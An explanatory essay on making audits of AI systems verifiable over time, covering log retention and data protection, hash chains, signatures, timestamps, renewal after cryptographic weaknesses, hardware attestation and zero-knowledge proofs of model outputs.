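The EU rules cover high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and would probably not apply to the shop's assistant. The EU has also postponed the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

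Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, and the system's purpose may require a longer one. But a company could keep its documentation for ten years and delete the logs after six months. An investigator in the third year could then read how the company had designed the system but would have no record of what the system did.

AS 1215 is a useful model for AI audits, although it doesn't apply to them. It requires working papers that let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the original auditor did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. Once the file is complete, the auditor may add documents but not remove any. The standard doesn't require the second auditor to repeat the work and get identical results, so it can accommodate variation in human judgement and model judges. An AI audit that followed it would still need to keep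 the transcripts, because no one could check a disputed verdict from a summary.

Transcripts often contain personal data such as names, addresses and complaints. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must not keep such data in identifiable form for longer than they need it, and people can often ask for its deletion. Exceptions apply when another law requires the data or someone needs it for a legal claim. The possibility of a dispute years later would be a weak reason to keep every customer's conversation.

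An auditor can avoid most of this conflict by writing the customer messages, as in the shop's audit, instead of collecting real ones. If the audit needs real conversations, the auditor should remove personal details before the judge scores the conversations, so that the stored text is exactly what the judge read. If the auditor removes the details afterwards and a verdict later changes, the edit is another possible cause.

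When a customer's transcript must be deleted, the auditor should note the deletion and its date so that a later reader doesn't mistake the gap for lost or hidden evidence. Deletion also limits what outsiders can check. Rahman's shared files leave out the original complaints, the prompts and the responses, so nobody can score the responses again.

Sunkavalli faced a similar restriction because the rules of the American essay collection forbid others from republishing the texts. The shared files therefore contain the scores, the essays' official identification numbers and a program that checks whether a separately obtained copy of the collection is the right one. An auditor could do the same with transcripts that only the audited company may hold. Later checks would then depend on the company keeping the transcripts and agreeing to share them.

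## Proving that the stored record is unaltered

A company that holds the only copy of the transcripts could edit them before handing them over, and an auditor who regrets a verdict could change it. Someone who checks the audit in 2032 therefore needs evidence that the files are the ones the auditor stored in 2026. Hashes, signatures and timestamps can provide that evidence with little effort.

### A chain of hashes

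The most widely used hash function, SHA-256, gives every file a code of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that logs the SHA-256 hash of every prompt and response, along with the model, temperature and seed. By default it stores the hashes without the text, which keeps the text private. An auditor can use a hash to check that a saved copy of the text is unaltered, but can't recover lost text from it.

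Separate hashes also don't reveal that someone has deleted an entry along with its hash. In a hash chain, each new hash covers the previous one as well. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, used such a chain to record the training of small AI agents on simple control tasks:

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash followed by the new entry).

Nobody would want to calculate SHA-256 by hand, so suppose the rule is to multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's number and keep the last three digits. The entry's number is the transcript number followed by 1 for a violation or 0 for none. The chain starts from 123, and someone later changes the second verdict from "violation" to "no violation":

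| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 1 | 10 | 7 × 123 + 10 = 871 | 10 | 871 |
| Transcript 2 | 21 | 7 × 871 + 21 = 6,118, so 118 | 20 | 117 |
| Transcript 3 | 30 | 7 × 118 + 30 = 856 | 30 | 849 |

The stored hash for transcript 2 is 118, but the altered entry gives 117, so the change is detectable. Someone careful would hide it by replacing the stored hashes with 117 and 849, which makes the chain consistent again. But if the auditor gave the last hash, 856, to the shop and the supplier in 2026, either of them can see that the chain now ends in 849 instead. One SHA-256 hash could protect a thousand entries in the same way.

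A change is easy to hide under the simplified rule, because adding 7 to the third entry's number would bring the last hash back to 856. With SHA-256, finding a change that restores the old hash would take about 2^256 attempts.

If the transcripts and the verdicts have separate chains, someone could attach a genuine verdict to the wrong transcript. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem in the records of AI agents, where a claim in an answer could be moved to a different record. Keeping the claim's source and the log of the agent's actions separately exposed only 18% of these swaps, while a single hash covering both exposed 99%. Each audit entry should therefore use one hash to cover the transcript, the verdict, the exact prompt and the version of the judge.

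An entry can also contain too much. Liu's first design included a counter and a label that had no effect on the training, so two identical runs produced different hashes. If the entry contains the hash of a transcript instead of its text, the auditor can delete a customer's conversation on request without breaking the chain.

### Signatures and timestamps

A hash chain doesn't show who made it, so the auditor can add a digital signature, which requires two linked keys. The auditor uses the private key, which stays secret, to calculate a signature from the last hash. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key made the signature. A certificate from a trusted organisation links the public key to the auditor's name.

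A signature doesn't prove the date, because the auditor could change a verdict in 2031, rebuild the chain and sign it with a date in 2026. An independent timestamping service prevents this. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, sets out the procedure:

1. The auditor sends the last hash to the service, which never sees the transcripts.
2. The service adds the time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result, known as a token.
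3. The auditor stores the token with the record.
4. A later reader recalculates the chain, compares its last hash with the one in the token, and verifies the service's signature.

The token proves that the record existed by that time, but the auditor could have altered the record before requesting the token. Requesting a token at the end of each day of testing leaves little opportunity for this.

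### Three proofs, not one score

Liu's ledger supports three kinds of proof. The hash chain shows that nobody has edited the record since it was written. Replaying the recorded actions shows that the same environment still responds the same way. The third proof traces each decision of a combined agent back to the rule and the source that produced it. Liu warns that these proofs "must not be merged" into one audit score, because a system can pass one and fail another.

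In Liu's results, the rules extracted from independently trained agents overlapped substantially, but on new states of the pole-balancing task the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what would be expected by chance with two possible actions. Averaging rule overlap and action agreement would have hidden this disagreement.

The shop's auditor should likewise report separately that the chain is intact, that the judge repeated 97% of its verdicts, and that it flagged 18 of the 20 labelled violations. In a combined score, a perfect chain could compensate for an inaccurate judge.

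### Why the evidence needs renewing

Certificates expire, and researchers find better attacks on signature schemes and hash functions. Suppose that in 2030 someone publishes a practical way to forge the timestamping service's signatures. In 2032 the supplier could argue that the auditor forged the token in 2031. The auditor can guard against this by getting a new timestamp on the old token in 2028, from a service that uses a stronger scheme. The new timestamp shows that the old token existed by 2028, before there was a known way to forge it. A new timestamp obtained in 2031 wouldn't rule out forgery, because the method would already be public.

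If the hash function is weak, a dishonest auditor could prepare two versions of a transcript with the same hash, seal one and later produce the other. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a function from 1995. To replace a weak hash, the auditor has to hash the original files again with a stronger function and have the new hashes timestamped together with the old token. Renewing the timestamp on the old token alone doesn't help, because the token contains only the weak hash.

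RFC 4998, a 2007 standard for long-term evidence records, covers both kinds of renewal. Someone must remain responsible for carrying them out, which is awkward for an audit firm whose paid work ended years ago.

### Does the cryptanalysis of 2026 change the advice?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced AI-discovered attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The cryptographer Aumasson explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that the AES attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and doesn't threaten the full version. HAWK-512's estimated security fell from 128 bits to at most 108, which makes an attack about a million times easier but still impractical. Birch reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) that HAWK had survived two years of expert review,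 and that its designers then withdrew it from the US standards process. The discovery of a weakness after that much review is a good reason not to seal a long-lived record with a new scheme alone.

The December announcements matter more for audits. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat", although the National Security Agency wants operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms faster.

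CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (2026) adds that from 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will reject certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme. Google gave no reason, and the idea that someone has found a flaw in elliptic curves is still speculation.

Most signatures in use today rely on elliptic curves or on RSA, an older scheme. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to phase out both. The plan discourages their use after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and forbids it under NIST's standards after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Five weeks after publishing the plan, NIST told CyberScoop that it was preparing a faster timetable.

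For audit records, this changes the advice on signatures but not on hashes. None of these announcements reports a weakness in SHA-256, and one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, SLH-DSA, can be built on it. The undisclosed weaknesses therefore probably don't affect SHA-256 in a way that would let someone alter a sealed record.

New records should carry a post-quantum signature, and preferably two of different kinds. Signing with both main standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, would protect the record if either one failed. A separate Anthropic paper reported theoretical weaknesses in the lattice mathematics that ML-DSA relies on. NIST (2026) assessed that research and remains confident in its standards, and CyberScoop reports that an attack based on it would almost certainly need a quantum computer and an enormous amount of computing power.

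An auditor whose timestamps rely on RSA or elliptic curves should renew them in 2027 rather than wait until 2030. Printing the last hash in a newspaper is a useful backup, because nobody can forge thousands of old paper copies.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

A hash chain protects a verdict only after the auditor records it, so an auditor could still record an invented verdict. Secure hardware can help prevent this. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software that the hardware loaded, which a remote party can verify using the manufacturer's keys.

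Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit system on this idea, for cases where the company won't share its model and the auditor won't share the test questions:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the test data.
2. An enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
3. The company and the auditor verify the attestation. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted code and data.
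4. The enclave runs the audit and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data.
5. A public log stores the statement, and customers can later confirm that they are using the audited model.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, versus $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Running without a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave itself raised it about another 2.2-fold. Limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

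Newer hardware removes most of that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company in this field, ran a 229-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's B200 GPUs in confidential mode. The model ran about 1.5% slower than normal on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight, although poor configurations ran 30–40% slower. They measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

An auditor could run a model judge in the same way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts the approach to a model that assesses grant applications. It cites a Microsoft service whose published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. The judge's answers could still vary randomly between runs, because the attestation covers only what ran.

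Everyone involved has to trust the hardware manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that enclaves are designed to resist attacks by software, so someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware and letting readers choose which to trust, but a single faulty enclave could then leak the model. An attestation is a signature, so the auditor also needs to timestamp and renew it like any other.

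### Proofs that don't reveal the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information it depends on. A company could publish a commitment to its model's weights, then prove that the committed model gave a particular output for a particular input. An outsider could verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a hardware manufacturer.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for audits. The company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduced the work by having the operator prove only part of the calculation. The operator divides a run of the model into chunks and commits to the values that pass between them. The verifier then selects some chunks at random, and the operator proves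 those together with the first and last.

| System | Largest model tested | Time to create the proof | Time to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered | Under half a second |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion parameters | 21 minutes for 5 of 163 chunks | 46 seconds |

These times are much shorter than the earlier system's 44 minutes per token, but neither row covers the entire calculation of a large model. In Lim and Yong's largest test, the verifier selected 3 of 161 chunks at random, so a single false chunk had a 1.9% chance of being selected. The verifier would need 37 independent audits to have a 50% chance of finding that chunk. It can request more chunks later, up to all of them, but a complete proof at the same rate would take about 11 hours.

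The random selection also has to come from a source outside the operator's control. If it depends only on the operator's own commitments, a dishonest operator can fabricate some values, see which chunks would be selected, and try again until the selection misses the false values. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Lim and Yong had to convert the model to simpler arithmetic before they could prove anything about it. In a test on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the converted version's most likely token matched the original's at about 85% of positions. A proof about a converted judge might therefore confirm a verdict that the original judge would not have given. Lim and Yong also don't claim that their prototype keeps the weights secret, so it offers verification without zero knowledge.

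### Sealed records of wrong results

A record has *integrity* if it has not changed since someone sealed it. This property is separate from both reproducibility and accuracy. If the auditor runs a judge once on a borderline transcript and seals the verdict, another run may well give the opposite verdict, but anyone can still confirm which verdict the auditor sealed. The random judge's verdict therefore has as much integrity as the text search's result. Replaying the text search, however, depends on integrity, because identical results mean little if someone has altered the transcripts.

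Hu and colleagues tested an integrity check by tampering with valid records in nine ways, such as changing a quotation or reordering events, and the check rejected all 144 altered records. They also submitted 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with their sources to pass a simple matching rule. The system accepted all 16, as intended, because the integrity check doesn't assess meaning. A hash chain would likewise have preserved all four of Horizon's entries for the £8,000 delivery.

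Hu and colleagues also assume that the software making the record is trustworthy, and Liu makes clear that an intact chain can't prove this. If the auditor leaves out an unfavourable run before sealing the chain, the chain will still be intact. The omission can be detected only if a plan filed beforehand lists the run.

Attested hardware would prevent the auditor from misreporting the result of a run, but not from choosing a poor test. Suppose the shop's assistant promises refunds only to angry customers, and the auditor sends it only polite messages. The chain, signature, timestamp and attestation could all be valid, and the audit would still report no violations.
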